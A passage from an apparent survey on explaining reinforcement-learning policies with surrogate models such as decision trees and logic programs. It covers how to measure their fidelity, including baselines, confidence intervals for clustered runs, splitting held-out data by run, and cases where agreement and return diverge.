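Qian and Zhao (2025), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, argue that the assumption holds with two actions but not with more, because one state can lie near several clusters. The example above suggests it can also fail with two. They therefore query the policy on each boundary state and use its action as the label. Since the boundary states come from the recordings, an investigator without query access could often read the same label from the log.

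They tested this on two video games. *Ms. Pac-Man* has nine actions and so 36 pairs of clusters, which gave 36 labelled states for fitting. *Road Runner* has 18 actions, which gave 153 states. Although these sets are small, choosing them took 1,000 recorded games for each policy. With only five games, the averages behind the Shapley values would be poor estimates, particularly for rare combinations of features.

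A small table can also leave out actions. One *Ms. Pac-Man* surrogate has scores for only four of the nine actions, and one for *Road Runner* covers five of 18. These surrogates can never choose the missing actions, though the networks may seldom use them either. Surrogates that matched their networks more often did not always play better. One matched its network in 82.9% of states but played badly, while another matched in only 54.7% and slightly outscored its network.

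The explanations were hard to interpret. The networks compress each screen into 16 unnamed numbers, so a typical test in the tree is whether feature 12 is at most 14,173.283. Even when the tree is short, a player can't tell from such tests whether the policy is avoiding a ghost.

### A small language and a preference for short programs

If the investigator already knows which concepts matter in a task, building them into the surrogate can greatly reduce the data it needs. *Few-Shot Bayesian Imitation Learning with Logical Program Policies* (Silver, Allen and colleagues, 2020) does this for six grid games in which each action is a click on a cell. In one of them, Nim, two players take turns removing matchsticks from two columns, and whoever takes the last matchstick wins. The winning tactic is to make the columns equal.

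The surrogate combines short programs that each test one property of a possible click. The programs are written in a language with five building blocks. A program starts either at the clicked cell or at a cell with a given content. It can then check that cell's content, move a fixed distance before checking, or scan in one direction to see which of two conditions is met first. For example, a program might test whether the cell to the right of the click is empty. The surrogate joins these tests with "and", "or" and "not", and allows a click if the whole formula is true.

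There are infinitely many formulas, so the method gives higher probability to those built from few, simple tests. These probabilities, set before any data is used, are called a *prior*. If cells have two possible contents, the test "the clicked cell holds a matchstick" has a prior probability of 1/16. The test "the cell one to the right holds a matchstick" has a prior probability of about 1/129, and checking one cell further is about a hundred times less likely again.

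Bayesian inference multiplies this prior by the probability that the formula, used as the policy, would produce the recorded clicks. When a formula allows several clicks, each is equally likely. Over 20 recorded moves, a formula that allows only the recorded click each time gives the record a probability of 1. A formula that allows the recorded click and one other each time gives it (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million. The second formula can have the higher posterior probability only if its prior is more than a million times higher.

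The search for good formulas works as follows:

1. Label every recorded click as correct and every other cell in the same state as incorrect. A few of these labels are wrong, because another click might have been just as good.
2. List the tests in order of their prior, starting with the simplest.
3. As the list grows, apply the tests to all the examples and fit a decision tree to the yes-or-no answers.
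4. Turn the tree into a formula and compute its prior times the probability of the record.
5. Keep the best 25 formulas, and choose each action by a vote weighted by these scores.

Step 1 helps explain how so much can be learned from one demonstration. Twenty moves on a 10-by-10 grid provide 20 examples of correct clicks and 1,980 of incorrect ones. The result is approximate because the search covers only formulas that the tree-fitting finds.

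Silver and colleagues found policies that won every held-out test game after one to five demonstrations. One demonstration was enough for a game about fencing in a sheep and two for Nim, while a chess-like game needed five. These demonstrations were well chosen, and policies learned from randomly chosen ones did less well on average.

The researchers also measured how many demonstrations neural networks needed for Nim and the chess-like game. A network designed to apply the same local pattern across the grid needed 100 and 500 respectively, while a standard convolutional network needed 1,000 and 5,000. They base their claim that the method uses 20 to 1,000 times less data on these figures.

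This result depended on more than the language. Keeping the formulas but treating them all as equally likely beforehand lowered the success rate in the chess-like game to 44%. A neural network given the answers to the first 10,000 tests won every test game in Nim but none in two of the other games.

The prior doesn't give a strong guarantee either. In the earlier learning-theory bound, ln(1/p) replaces ln|H|, where p is the candidate's prior probability, fixed before seeing the data. A formula with nine tests like "the cell one to the right holds a matchstick" has ln(1/p) of about 44. If it fits 100 independent states, the bound on its error is (44 + 3)/100, or 47%. The learned formulas did much better than this bound because the formula language suited the games.

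The main weakness of this evidence for explaining a trained network is that the demonstrations came from hand-written expert policies, each following a tactic that a person could state in a sentence or two. A network may have learned a policy with no short description, in which case the prior penalizes the correct explanation. Even for these experts, the learned formulas contained between 9 and 97 tests, some of them redundant.

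The researchers tested imperfect demonstrations by making 20% of the Nim moves random and allowing the method to treat some moves as noise. A small allowance worked well. With no allowance, the search found no formula that fitted, and with a large one it settled on an overly simple formula and treated every move that didn't fit as noise. The method could discard a network's systematic quirks in the same way, which may be exactly what an auditor wants to find.

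The researchers also tried the video game Breakout, using a single demonstration of 500 frames from a simple hand-written expert policy. The learned policy matched the expert's reward of 3 in all ten test games of that length. When the games continued, it earned 8.8 on average before losing the ball, whereas the expert can keep playing for several thousand frames. The search considered 120,000 programs, and the researchers kept it manageable by specifying the colours of the ball and the paddle.

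### Rules in terms that people supply

Inductive logic programming is an older way to combine examples with built-in concepts. It searches for logical rules that, together with known facts, account for the examples. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* applies it to a simulated car that has to cross a road junction by slowing down, holding its speed or speeding up. The car's network receives up to 90 numbers, six for each of up to 15 vehicles.

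The researchers replaced these numbers with six concepts. Five concern another vehicle: whether it is in the same lane, directly in front, crossing the junction, farther away than some distance, or closer than some distance. The sixth is whether the car itself is crossing. For each recorded step, the program ILASP receives the facts that are true, the action the network took, and the actions it didn't take. It then looks for the shortest set of rules that reproduces the network's choices. According to the resulting rules, the car sets its speed mainly by its distance from vehicles crossing the junction, and speeds up only when nothing is in the way.

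To measure how well the rules describe each action, the paper defines an *activation rate*. For speeding up, it is

(times the network sped up and the rules called for it) / (times the network sped up).

If the network sped up 40 times and the rules gave the same action in 30 of those cases, the activation rate is 0.75. A separate figure for each action is useful because overall agreement can be high even when the rules describe a rare action badly.

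But the activation rate doesn't count false alarms. A rule that always calls for speeding up scores a perfect 1 for that action, even if the network usually brakes. ILASP would reject such a rule during fitting, because its examples include the actions the network didn't take, but the activation rate on new runs would not reveal a rule that calls for speeding up only somewhat too often. It helps to also report how often the network sped up when the rules called for it. If the rules called for it 60 times and the network sped up in 30 of those cases, that figure is 0.5.

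### What a missing concept does to an explanation

All six junction concepts depend only on the vehicles' positions, but the network also receives their speeds and headings. If it brakes for a distant car because that car is approaching fast, no rule in this language can express the reason. The search would have to use distance as a stand-in for speed, and a reader might conclude that the network doesn't react to speed.

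Any supplied language has this limitation, and neither more recorded runs nor more queries can fix it. The traffic-simulator trees that lacked information about junctions had the same problem.

An investigator can at least look for signs of a missing concept. If two states have the same description in the supplied language but the policy acts differently in them, no rule in that language can be right about both. Suppose 50 junction states share one description, and the network brakes in 35 of them and holds its speed in 15. Any rule must get at least 15 wrong. Adding up these unavoidable errors over all descriptions gives the smallest possible number of errors on those states, whatever the search method. If this minimum is high, the investigator can compare the conflicting states in the original numbers to see what differs, such as the speed of the other car.

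A minimum of zero is less informative, because when the language is detailed and the log is small, few states share a description and conflicts are unlikely to appear. An investigator who can query the network can get more evidence by taking a recorded state, changing only the other car's speed, and seeing whether the network's action changes.

### Looking several steps ahead from one state

A surrogate can also need less data because it describes only part of the policy's behavior. A *local policy tree* starts from one chosen state and predicts the policy's next several actions. Each branch is one way events might unfold, rather than an answer to a question about the current state as in a decision tree.

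An investigator who has a simulator and can query the target policy can build such a tree by starting the simulator in the chosen state and running the policy many times. At each step, they group similar outcomes and record the policy's action and the share of runs in each group. At the road junction, the tree might begin with the car holding its speed. In 70 of 100 simulated runs, the other driver gives way and the policy speeds up, and in the remaining 30 the policy brakes. With 100 runs, these estimated shares have a standard error of about 5 percentage points.

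The number of branches limits how many steps such a tree can cover. If each step has two possible outcomes, five steps produce 32 branches, so a readable tree has to merge those that lead to the same action. In cart-pole there is nothing to merge, because the chosen state determines every later push unless the policy is random.

Building the tree requires a simulator and a starting state, but no other recorded data. A log alone is a poor substitute for the simulator because it contains only one continuation of each recorded state, so an investigator would have to pool similar states from different runs to estimate how often each outcome occurs. The tree also doesn't show why the policy acts as it does, or what it would do from any other starting state. The likely sequence of actions may still be enough for an operator deciding whether to let a controller continue for the next minute.

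## How is fidelity measured on held-out points, and how certain is the figure?

A close fit to the recorded actions is weak evidence about the next run, so an investigator sets some of the labelled states aside before fitting and later compares the surrogate's action with the target policy's on each of them. The usual measure of fidelity is the share of these held-out points on which the two agree:

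fidelity = (1/n) × Σ 1[T(s) = π(s)],

where n is the number of held-out points, T(s) is the surrogate's action in state s and π(s) is the target policy's. The bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, so 90 matches in 100 points give a fidelity of 90%.

### What a constant rule would score

A constant rule, which gives the same action in every state, can have high fidelity, as with the valve that a policy leaves alone in 97% of steps. Real policies can favor one action almost as heavily. In *XRL-Bench*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024) recorded a trained Flappy Bird policy that does nothing about ten times as often as it flaps. The rule "never flap" would match about 91% of its actions, but the bird would crash every time. In some of the recordings used for *ReShap*, the policy takes only one action, so a constant rule always matches it.

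A fidelity figure needs a baseline next to it, namely the score of a rule that always gives the most common action. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) fitted a tree with 100 leaves to a network that reconfigures a simulated electricity grid. The tree chose the network's preferred action, out of 219 possible actions, in 78.3% of test states. But one leaf covers 89.6% of the samples and always gives the same action. A rule that gave this action everywhere would differ from the tree in at most 10.4% of samples. If test states reach that leaf equally often, the rule should agree with the network at least 67.9% of the time, and the other 99 leaves together add at most 10.4 percentage points.

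The same tree's action was among the network's three most probable actions in 99.9% of test states. By the same arithmetic, the constant rule would score at least 89% on this looser measure.

### Scores that reveal a missed action

Suppose the policy pushes left in 10 of 100 held-out states. A tree matches 8 of those left pushes but also pushes left in 8 states where the policy pushes right. It therefore disagrees with the policy in 10 states, the same number as a rule that always pushes right.

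| Measure | Always push right | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Recall for left pushes | 0 | 0.80 |
| F1 score for left pushes | 0 | 0.62 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.56 |

*Recall* is the share of the policy's left pushes that the surrogate reproduces, here 8 of 10. (The activation rate in the road-junction study is a recall.) *Precision* is the share of the surrogate's left pushes that the policy also makes, here 8 of 16. The F1 score combines them:

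F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

*Cohen's kappa* is (A − C)/(1 − C), where A is the observed agreement and C is the agreement expected by chance, given how often the policy and the model explaining it each push left. For the tree, C is 0.1 × 0.16 + 0.9 × 0.84, or 0.772.

In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, Anglin (2026) recommends looking at precision and recall separately as well as at F1, since one F1 score can hide a large difference between the two. With more than two actions, an investigator can compute F1 for each and take the unweighted average. An action the policy took five times counts as much as one it took 500 times, so the average reflects rare behaviour better but is unstable on a small log.

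### Forces, valve settings and random policies

For actions that are amounts, the usual measure is the mean squared error,

MSE = (1/n) × Σ (T(s) − π(s))²,

which Lopez-Miguel and colleagues compute on test data. Its size depends on the units of the action, so it needs a baseline too. The natural one is a rule that always gives the average action. In the earlier example with forces of −3, −1, 2 and 6, that rule had an error of 11.5 and the two-leaf tree 2.5, so the tree accounted for 1 − 2.5/11.5, or 78%, of the variation. On held-out points this share can be negative, which means that the surrogate does worse than the average.

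If a policy chooses actions at random, this limits how often a surrogate can agree with it. For example, if a policy pushes right with probability 0.7 in every state, no fixed rule can match more than 70% of its recorded pushes on average, and the policy itself would match only 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%, if it chose again. *Staged Semantic Distillation* (2026) uses the policy's agreement with itself as the baseline. It divides the surrogate's score by the score the original system gets when it chooses again on the same information, with every action weighted equally in both scores. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, instead compares the surrogate with the policy's most probable action. This removes the limit, but it requires the policy's probabilities, and the explanation doesn't show how often the policy chooses a different action.

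### Weighting disagreements by their cost

With two actions, the cost of a wrong push is VIPER's weight w(s), the future reward lost by making it once. A cost-weighted agreement is then

Σ w(s) × 1[T(s) = π(s)] / Σ w(s).

Suppose a wrong push loses 1 point in each of 90 held-out states and 50 points in each of the other 10. A tree that is wrong in ten of the 1-point states has an agreement of 90% and a weighted agreement of 98%, while a tree that is wrong in five of the 50-point states has an agreement of 95% and a weighted agreement of 58%. When several wrong actions are possible and they lose different numbers of points, reporting the average number of points lost per state is simpler.

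These costs assume that the target policy takes over again after each mistake. If the surrogate stays in control, the exact loss of return is

J(π) − J(T) = 1/(1 − γ) × Σ d(s) × A(s, π(s)).

Here J is the expected return with rewards discounted by a factor γ per step, and d(s) is the discounted share of time that the target policy spends in state s. A(s, π(s)) is the gain from taking the target policy's action once in state s and then following the surrogate, compared with following the surrogate from the start. This gain is zero wherever the two policies agree, so only states where they disagree contribute.

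Garrido-Merchán used this identity to check rules extracted from a network on a key-and-door task with 16,944 reachable states, few enough to query the policy in every one. The usual worst-case bound uses only the disagreement rate ε and limits the loss in return to 2Rε/(1 − γ)², where R is the largest reward per step. With γ = 0.99, this bound is useless once ε exceeds 1%, because the returns of any two policies can't differ by more than 200R. The bound based on how much return is lost at each disagreement was typically about 13,700 times tighter. But it requires the surrogate's own values in every state where it disagrees with the policy, which an investigator can't get from a few recordings.

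For an explanation, a weighted score is best reported next to the plain one, because odd habits in low-stakes states barely affect it.

### Perturbation tests that share the name

Many papers use "fidelity" for tests of feature rankings, as Cheng and colleagues do. *XRL-Bench* includes four such tests. Two replace features with a neutral value such as zero and measure how often the network's action stays the same. The action should usually change when the explanation ranks the replaced features as important, and usually stay the same when it ranks them as unimportant. The other two add a little noise to the k most important or least important features and measure the average change in the network's output, E|f(s) − f(s′)|.

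These tests can contradict one another. On cart-pole, TabularSHAP did best of seven methods on both replacement tests. The network rarely kept its action when the features TabularSHAP ranked as important were masked (a score of 0.134), and nearly always kept it when the unimportant ones were masked (0.960). But adding noise to the unimportant features changed the output more (0.522) than adding noise to the important ones (0.452). Zero is also an odd neutral value for cart-pole, because an angle of zero means the pole is upright, not that the measurement is missing.

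TabularSHAP's rankings come from a large set of trees fitted to the network's recorded actions. None of the four scores measures how often those trees choose the same action as the network.

### How certain is 90 out of 100?

Another 100 states would probably give a slightly different score. If the points are independent, the *Wilson interval* gives a good range for the true fidelity:

[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n),

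where p is the observed fidelity and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.9 and n = 100, it runs from 0.83 to 0.94.

The more familiar formula, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), is unreliable for small samples and high scores. With 20 matches out of 20, it gives an interval of zero width. In Anglin's simulations with 20 points and a true score of 95%, the interval contained that score only 66% of the time. For F1, which has no equally simple formula, Anglin recommends resampling the held-out points many times, after adding one invented point for each combination of the two models' actions, so that a lucky sample without errors doesn't make the score look certain.

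Precision and recall are calculated from fewer points than overall agreement. The tree's recall of 0.80 is based on ten left pushes, and its Wilson interval runs from 0.49 to 0.94.

The difference between two rules' scores on the same points is also uncertain. Suppose a tree corrects eight of the constant rule's ten errors but makes four new ones, scoring 94% against 90%. The two rules differ in 12 states, and the tree is right in eight of them. If each rule were equally likely to be right in each of those states, a split at least that uneven would occur 39% of the time. The three-point gain from queries in the 2017 cart-pole experiment, which used 100 test states, needs the same caution.

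Anglin calculates that, at a true score of 90%, an interval of plus or minus 5 percentage points requires about 140 independent held-out points, and an interval of plus or minus 2.5 percentage points requires about 550.

### Five runs of 20 states

A tree's predictions for states from the same run tend to be right or wrong together. If the tree misplaces the threshold for a leaning pole, it will make a series of errors in a run where the pole leans for a while. Suppose the 100 points come from five held-out runs of 20 states each, with 20, 20, 20, 17 and 13 matches. The total is still 90, but all 10 errors are in two runs.

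The *intra-class correlation*, ρ, measures this clustering as the share of the variation in matches that lies between runs. For these five runs, it is about 0.2. The *design effect* then says how many times larger the variance of the score is than it would be for independent points:

design effect = 1 + ρ × (B − 1),

where B is the number of states per run. Here it is 1 + 0.2 × 19, or 4.8, so the 100 states are worth about 100/4.8, or 21, independent ones. Putting n = 20.8 into the Wilson formula widens the interval to 0.70–0.97.

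Even this is somewhat optimistic, because the variation between runs is estimated from only five runs. Anglin corrects for that by multiplying the effective sample size by (1.96/t)², where t is the corresponding value from Student's t-distribution, with degrees of freedom equal to the number of runs minus one. For five runs, t is 2.78, which leaves about ten effective points and an interval from 0.60 to 0.98.

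Recording longer runs adds little to the effective sample. Five runs of 200 states contain ten times as much data as five runs of 20, but if ρ stays at 0.2, the effective sample rises only from 21 to about 25. It can never exceed 25, the number of runs divided by ρ. States far apart in a run may be less closely related than neighbours, so a long run could add somewhat more than this. In Anglin's calculations for text samples, with ρ = 0.1 and a score of 90%, 400 texts gave an interval of plus or minus 4 points when each person contributed 10 texts, and plus or minus 9 points when each contributed 50.

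A confidence interval that ignores the clusters can be badly misleading. Anglin found that, with about 30 texts per person, a true score of 90% and ρ of about 0.11, a nominal 95% interval contained the true score only about 65% of the time. Intervals corrected for both the effective sample size and the number of people contained it close to 95% of the time.

Another common correction, described in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), computes a standard error from the total deviation in each cluster. For the five runs above it gives 0.062, about twice the uncorrected 0.030. An interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate runs from 0.78 to 1.02, but fidelity cannot exceed 1. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against such intervals for small samples. Of the methods it compared on clustered data, only a Bayesian model with a separate score for each cluster had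 the right coverage at every sample size. *Beyond Point Estimates* (Hong, Lim and Bae, 2026) gives intervals for a wide range of scores on clustered data, and formulas for planning the sample, but its guarantees hold as the number of clusters grows large. For five runs, the corrected Wilson interval seems a reasonable choice, as long as readers know that ρ is a rough guess.

### When there are no disagreements

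A surrogate that matches the policy on all 100 independent points may still be wrong elsewhere. Because these points played no part in the fitting, the (1 − ε)ⁿ from the earlier learning-theory bound applies without a count of possible trees. Setting it equal to 0.05 gives an upper limit on the error rate of

1 − 0.05^(1/n),

a formula that *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* uses for side effects that have not yet appeared in a trial. For 100 points, the limit is 3%. A handy approximation is 3/n, the "rule of three", which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

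With runs instead of independent points, the investigator also cannot estimate ρ, because there is no variation to divide up. One safe option is to count runs. If the surrogate matches every action in five held-out runs, the formula with n = 5 gives an upper bound of 45% on the share of runs in which it could still disagree with the policy somewhere.

Some errors occur in situations that the sample doesn't contain. A kind of state that occurs once in 200 steps is absent from 100 independent points with probability 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%. About 600 independent points are needed for a 95% chance of including at least one. Recorded runs are more likely to miss rare states because these states come in stretches. If one run in ten includes a gust of wind that lasts for 10 of its 200 steps, gusts also make up one step in 200. A thousand independent states would almost certainly include a gust,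 but five complete runs, which also contain 1,000 states, would include none 59% of the time.

### Why whole runs should be held out

The simplest way to get held-out points is to shuffle all the recorded states and set aside a fifth of them, but the test then mostly measures how well the tree fits the recorded runs. In a cart-pole log, for example, step 101 is often in the test set while steps 100 and 102, which are nearly identical to it, are in the fitting set.

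Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, measured a similar effect with smartphone data from 30 people who were sitting, standing, lying down, walking or using stairs. They trained a model to recognise the activity from short recordings of movement. When they divided the recordings at random between training and testing, the error was about 2%, even with data from only two people. When they split the data by person, so that the model was tested on people it had not seen, the error was 27% with two people and fell to between 7% and 9% with 30. In a simulation with a known true error, the split by person gave a much closer estimate than the random split, which was most misleading when there were few people. Almost half of the published studies they reviewed had used a random split.

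The gap could be smaller for a control policy, because a fixed policy follows the same rule in every run, while two people may walk differently. A new run differs only in the states it visits, and if the cart-pole runs all start near upright, those states may be similar too. The investigator would have to test on complete runs to find out.

Fitting on the early part of each run and testing on the late part only partly removes the inflation in the score. *The frame-level leakage trap* (2026) compares three ways to split video scenes for an image-processing task. A random split of frames gave a score of 17.65 decibels, a split by time within each scene 17.28, and a split by whole scenes 16.16. Most of the inflation remained after the split by time because the characters, materials and lighting stay the same throughout a scene. In cart-pole, both parts of a run similarly follow from the same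 starting state.

Splitting by complete run is possible even with modest data. *Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations* (2026) divides 35 runs into groups of 12, 12 and 11, and *LeHami* (2026) splits pendulum recordings by run and checks that no run is in two groups. *PAVE* (2026), which concerns robot policies, also keeps every derived copy with the run it came from. If an investigator fits a surrogate by adding noise to recorded states and querying the policy on the results, the new points likewise belong in the same group as the original run. Anything estimated from the states, such as a mixture model or a set of cluster centres, also has to be computed without the held-out run.

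Holding out only one of the five recorded runs would not show how fidelity varies from run to run. The earlier stability check produced five trees, each fitted without one of the runs, so each tree can be tested on the run it did not use. The average score describes trees fitted to four runs, not the final tree fitted to all five. The five scores are also not fully independent, because the trees share most of their data.

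### Choosing a tree with the test points

Researchers usually try several depths, pruning penalties or sets of features and keep the tree that does best on the held-out points. The winning tree's score is then too high, because it won partly by luck. Suppose 20 trees all have a true fidelity of 85% and make their errors independently. On 100 independent points, the best of them will score about 91% on average. With 21 independent points, roughly the effective sample size of the five runs of 20 states, there is a 49% chance that at least one tree gets a perfect score. Real trees tend to err in the same states, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it.

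Splitting the data by run does not prevent implicit reuse of the test data. *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* calls this reuse the most important remaining problem with splits by person, because the developer has seen everyone's data even if the algorithm hasn't. *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* (2024) gives the standard advice to use a test set only at the end, and notes that work on imitation learning tends to avoid test sets.

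With five runs, this advice might mean using three for fitting, one for choosing settings and one for the final test, which is very little data for each purpose. It is often better to choose the settings beforehand, such as a depth of 2 because a reader can take that in. Every run not used for fitting can then go towards an unbiased final score.

### Whose states should the points come from?

A tree's fidelity depends on which states are used to measure it. Suppose a tree matches the policy in 98% of states with the pole nearly upright and in 60% of states with the pole leaning. If the policy keeps the pole nearly upright 99% of the time, the tree's fidelity on the policy's states is 97.6%. If the tree lets the pole lean 20% of the time when it is in control, its fidelity on its own states is 90.4%. On an equal mix of the two sets of states, its fidelity is 94%.

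An explanation of what the policy normally does should be scored on states from the policy's own runs. States the tree reaches when it runs are more relevant to someone who plans to use the tree in place of the policy. DAgger fits the tree to a pool of both, as in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), so fidelity on points held out from that pool reflects a mix of the two, in proportions that depend on the training schedule.

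Testing on deliberately chosen states can also make sense. Dmitruka and Freivalds recorded only states in which at least one power line was above 85% of its limit, because that is when switching matters. Their 78.3% figure therefore applies to a grid under stress and provides little evidence about quiet periods. If there are enough points, the clearest report gives separate scores for ordinary and difficult states, with the number of runs behind each.

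### A test with 20,000 held-out points

In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (June 2026), Farooq and Iqbal trained teams of simulated drones to find targets on a grid while exchanging messages. They fitted a CART decision tree to each drone's network, using 100,000 state-action pairs from 1,000 runs, and measured fidelity on 20,000 held-out pairs. For teams of five, fidelity was 97.9%, with a spread of 1.2 percentage points over five random seeds.

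If the 20,000 points were independent, the 95% interval would be only about ±0.2 percentage points. If they came from 200 runs of 100 points each, with a correlation of 0.2 within each run, it would still be under ±1 percentage point. The spread between seeds is therefore a more important source of uncertainty here than the number of points.

The paper is less clear about how the points were separated. It describes the 20,000 pairs as disjoint from the 100,000 used for fitting, so no pair is in both sets, but both sets could still come from the same runs. For another dataset, used to model neighbouring drones, it specifies separate runs. If the split was by pair rather than by run, 97.9% may be too high for new runs. The inflation is probably much smaller with 1,000 runs than it would be with five, since new runs are likely to resemble some of those already in the data.

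The 97.9% figure also comes from a very large tree, with about 1,800 questions. Limiting the depth to 10 instead of 15 reduced fidelity to 91.2%. Farooq and Iqbal suggest giving people extracted subtrees of 8 to 15 nodes that lead to collision-prone situations, but the 97.9% does not apply to these subtrees on their own. The choice of features mattered more than depth, as a tree of the same depth fitted to the raw observations reached only 78.2%.

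A high fidelity score gives only a weak guarantee about safety. With an error rate of 2.1% and runs of 200 steps, the paper's worst-case bound on how much the network's collision probability can exceed the tree's is 200 × 0.021 = 4.2, which is uninformative because probabilities cannot exceed 1. The researchers therefore simulated the network directly for 10,000 runs and found collisions in 0.2% of them, compared with the 0.3% predicted from the trees.

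About 68% of the disagreements between the trees and the networks were in crowded areas, and only 7% were in states close to a collision. Those 7% amount to about 0.15% of all states, but the disagreement rate near collisions depends on how common such states are. If near-collisions make up 10% of all states, the trees disagree with the networks in about 1.5% of them, but if they make up 1%, the rate is about 15%.

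## Does a surrogate that agrees with the policy also act and reason like it?

A surrogate with high fidelity can still perform very differently from the policy when it takes control, as the corridor example behind VIPER showed. It can also choose the same actions based on different inputs. Recent experiments with trained networks have found both problems.

### Agreement and return can point in opposite directions

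*ReShap*, from November 2026, compares three kinds of surrogate on the moon-landing task LunarLander and the video games *Ms. Pac-Man* and *Road Runner*. Each task has three target policies, trained with the standard algorithms DQN, A2C and PPO. The method runs each policy for 1,000 episodes, records every state and action, and fits all three surrogates to the full record.

The three surrogates are a decision tree, a logistic regression and a linear regression. The logistic regression scores each action with a weighted sum of the features and picks the action with the highest score. The linear regression computes a single weighted sum and rounds it to the nearest action number. The table shows how much of the network's return each surrogate earned on LunarLander.

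| Network trained with | Tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 81.8% | 99.1% | −258.1% |
| A2C | 55.0% | 44.9% | −598.8% |
| DQN | 45.6% | 198.4% | −1,471.0% |

The tree chose the same action as the DQN network in 78.0% of states, and the logistic regression did so in 73.0%. In a landing of 300 steps, those rates would mean about 66 disagreements for the tree and 81 for the logistic regression. Despite agreeing more often, the tree earned less than half the network's return, while the logistic regression earned almost twice the network's return. The logistic regression's disagreements improved the landing on balance, so someone who used it to look for the network's mistakes would miss some of them.

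The percentages may exaggerate the contrast, because the researchers count the DQN network among the weaker ones, and doubling a small return takes fewer points than doubling a large one.

Linear regression failed on LunarLander because it treats action numbers as quantities. Action 1 fires the left engine, action 2 the main engine and action 3 the right engine. If a state's features favor the left and right engines equally, the regression outputs a value near 2 and the lander fires its main engine.

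The trees earned between 98.9% and 102.7% of the DQN and PPO networks' return on *Road Runner*, and almost exactly the same return as the networks on *Ms. Pac-Man*. The A2C results for both video games are uninformative because each A2C network chose the same action at every recorded step (173,506 steps of *Ms. Pac-Man* and 278,159 of *Road Runner*).

The paper concludes that return should be the main measure and fidelity a secondary one. That makes sense for a replacement controller but not for an explanation, because even at 78.0% agreement the tree gets the policy's action wrong in more than one state in five. The scores are also for the full trees, while the printed trees stop after three levels of questions.

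The October 2025 version of the method, by Qian and Zhao, fitted surrogates only to states near the boundaries between actions. In that version, a logistic regression for the PPO network in *Ms. Pac-Man* had 82.9% fidelity but played poorly. The 2026 version used every visited state, and the same combination kept 74.1% of the network's return. Using every state probably helped, but the comparison doesn't isolate that effect. The networks, or at least the features, must also have changed, because the first split in the *Ms. Pac-Man* tree for PPO had a threshold of about 14,173 in the earlier version and 0.81 in the later one.

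The power-grid study by Dmitruka and Freivalds found a similar result, with less doubt about scale. The 100-leaf tree had a fidelity of 78.3%, while a random forest of 100 trees reached only 63.3%. Yet the two performed almost identically in 100 simulated episodes, with average rewards of 5,584 and 5,581, and each kept the grid running for the full three weeks in 59 episodes. The network averaged 4,530 and lasted the full three weeks in 37.

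One proposed explanation is that the network samples actions from its probabilities and so sometimes takes a poor one, while the tree always chooses the same action in a given state. Running the network with its most probable action every time would test this. If the gap closed, the tree's advantage would come from removing the randomness, not from better rules.

### The same score from different movements

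Even equal returns can hide a difference in behaviour. Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, fitted a tree to a network that balances a pole by applying a force of any strength between −3 and 3. To include near-falls in the data, they added random noise to the network's actions while recording. They also gave the tree an extra feature,

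urgency = angle + K × angular velocity,

where K is a fixed weight. A pole that leans right but swings back quickly has low urgency. One question about urgency draws a slanted boundary between angle and angular velocity, which let them limit the tree to a depth of 7.

The tree kept the pole up for all 1,000 steps in each of 50 test runs, so its return was the same as the network's. But the tree let the pole swing steadily between two angles and kept reversing the force, and the network held it almost still.

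The pole swings back and forth because the tree's outputs are fixed. Suppose the network pushes more gently as the pole approaches upright, while the tree applies a force of 0.5 for any small lean to the right and −0.5 for any small lean to the left. The tree can't reduce its force near upright, so the pole passes upright, the force reverses, and the pole swings back. On a real machine, the constant reversals would wear out the motor and joints.

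Besides return, Al-Tamari and Kadour therefore measure the largest angle the pole reaches after settling and how often the force changes direction. In the sequence 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5, for example, the direction changes in three of the four transitions, or 75%. Comparing such figures between the policy's runs and the surrogate's tests behaviour better than comparing returns, although it requires simulator access.

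The paper's figure for the angle, a swing of about 0.5 radians to either side, can't be right as it stands, because the paper also says that a run fails beyond 0.209 radians. Fifty successes without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6%, so the runs don't prove that the tree is stable, contrary to the paper's claim.

### Two trees that fit the same log

Even a surrogate that agrees with the policy and produces similar motion could be wrong about which inputs the policy uses. Here are six invented cart-pole states, all with the pole nearly upright, from runs in which the cart drifts slowly away from the centre.

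| Row | Cart position | Cart velocity | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.40 | −0.20 | left |
| 2 | −0.24 | −0.12 | left |
| 3 | −0.10 | −0.05 | left |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.04 | right |
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.11 | right |
| 6 | 0.36 | 0.18 | right |

The velocity is always half the position, so splitting on position ≤ −0.01 and splitting on velocity ≤ −0.005 both separate the actions perfectly. CART scores the two splits equally. In scikit-learn, the random seed breaks the tie, so the apparent reason for an action could change with the seed.

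Held-out runs don't help if the cart drifts the same way in them, because both trees will again match every action. The investigator needs a state where the trees disagree, such as a cart that is right of centre and moving left. At position 0.30 and velocity −0.15, the position tree pushes right and the velocity tree pushes left.

If the policy pushes left, the position tree is wrong. But the velocity tree is not yet right, because the policy may combine the two inputs. The rule "push right if position + 4 × velocity is above 0" also fits all six rows and also pushes left here. A second query, further from the centre at the same velocity, separates it from the velocity tree:

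| Rule | Position 0.30, velocity −0.15 | Position 1.00, velocity −0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Position tree | right | right |
| Velocity tree | left | left |
| Combined rule | left | right |

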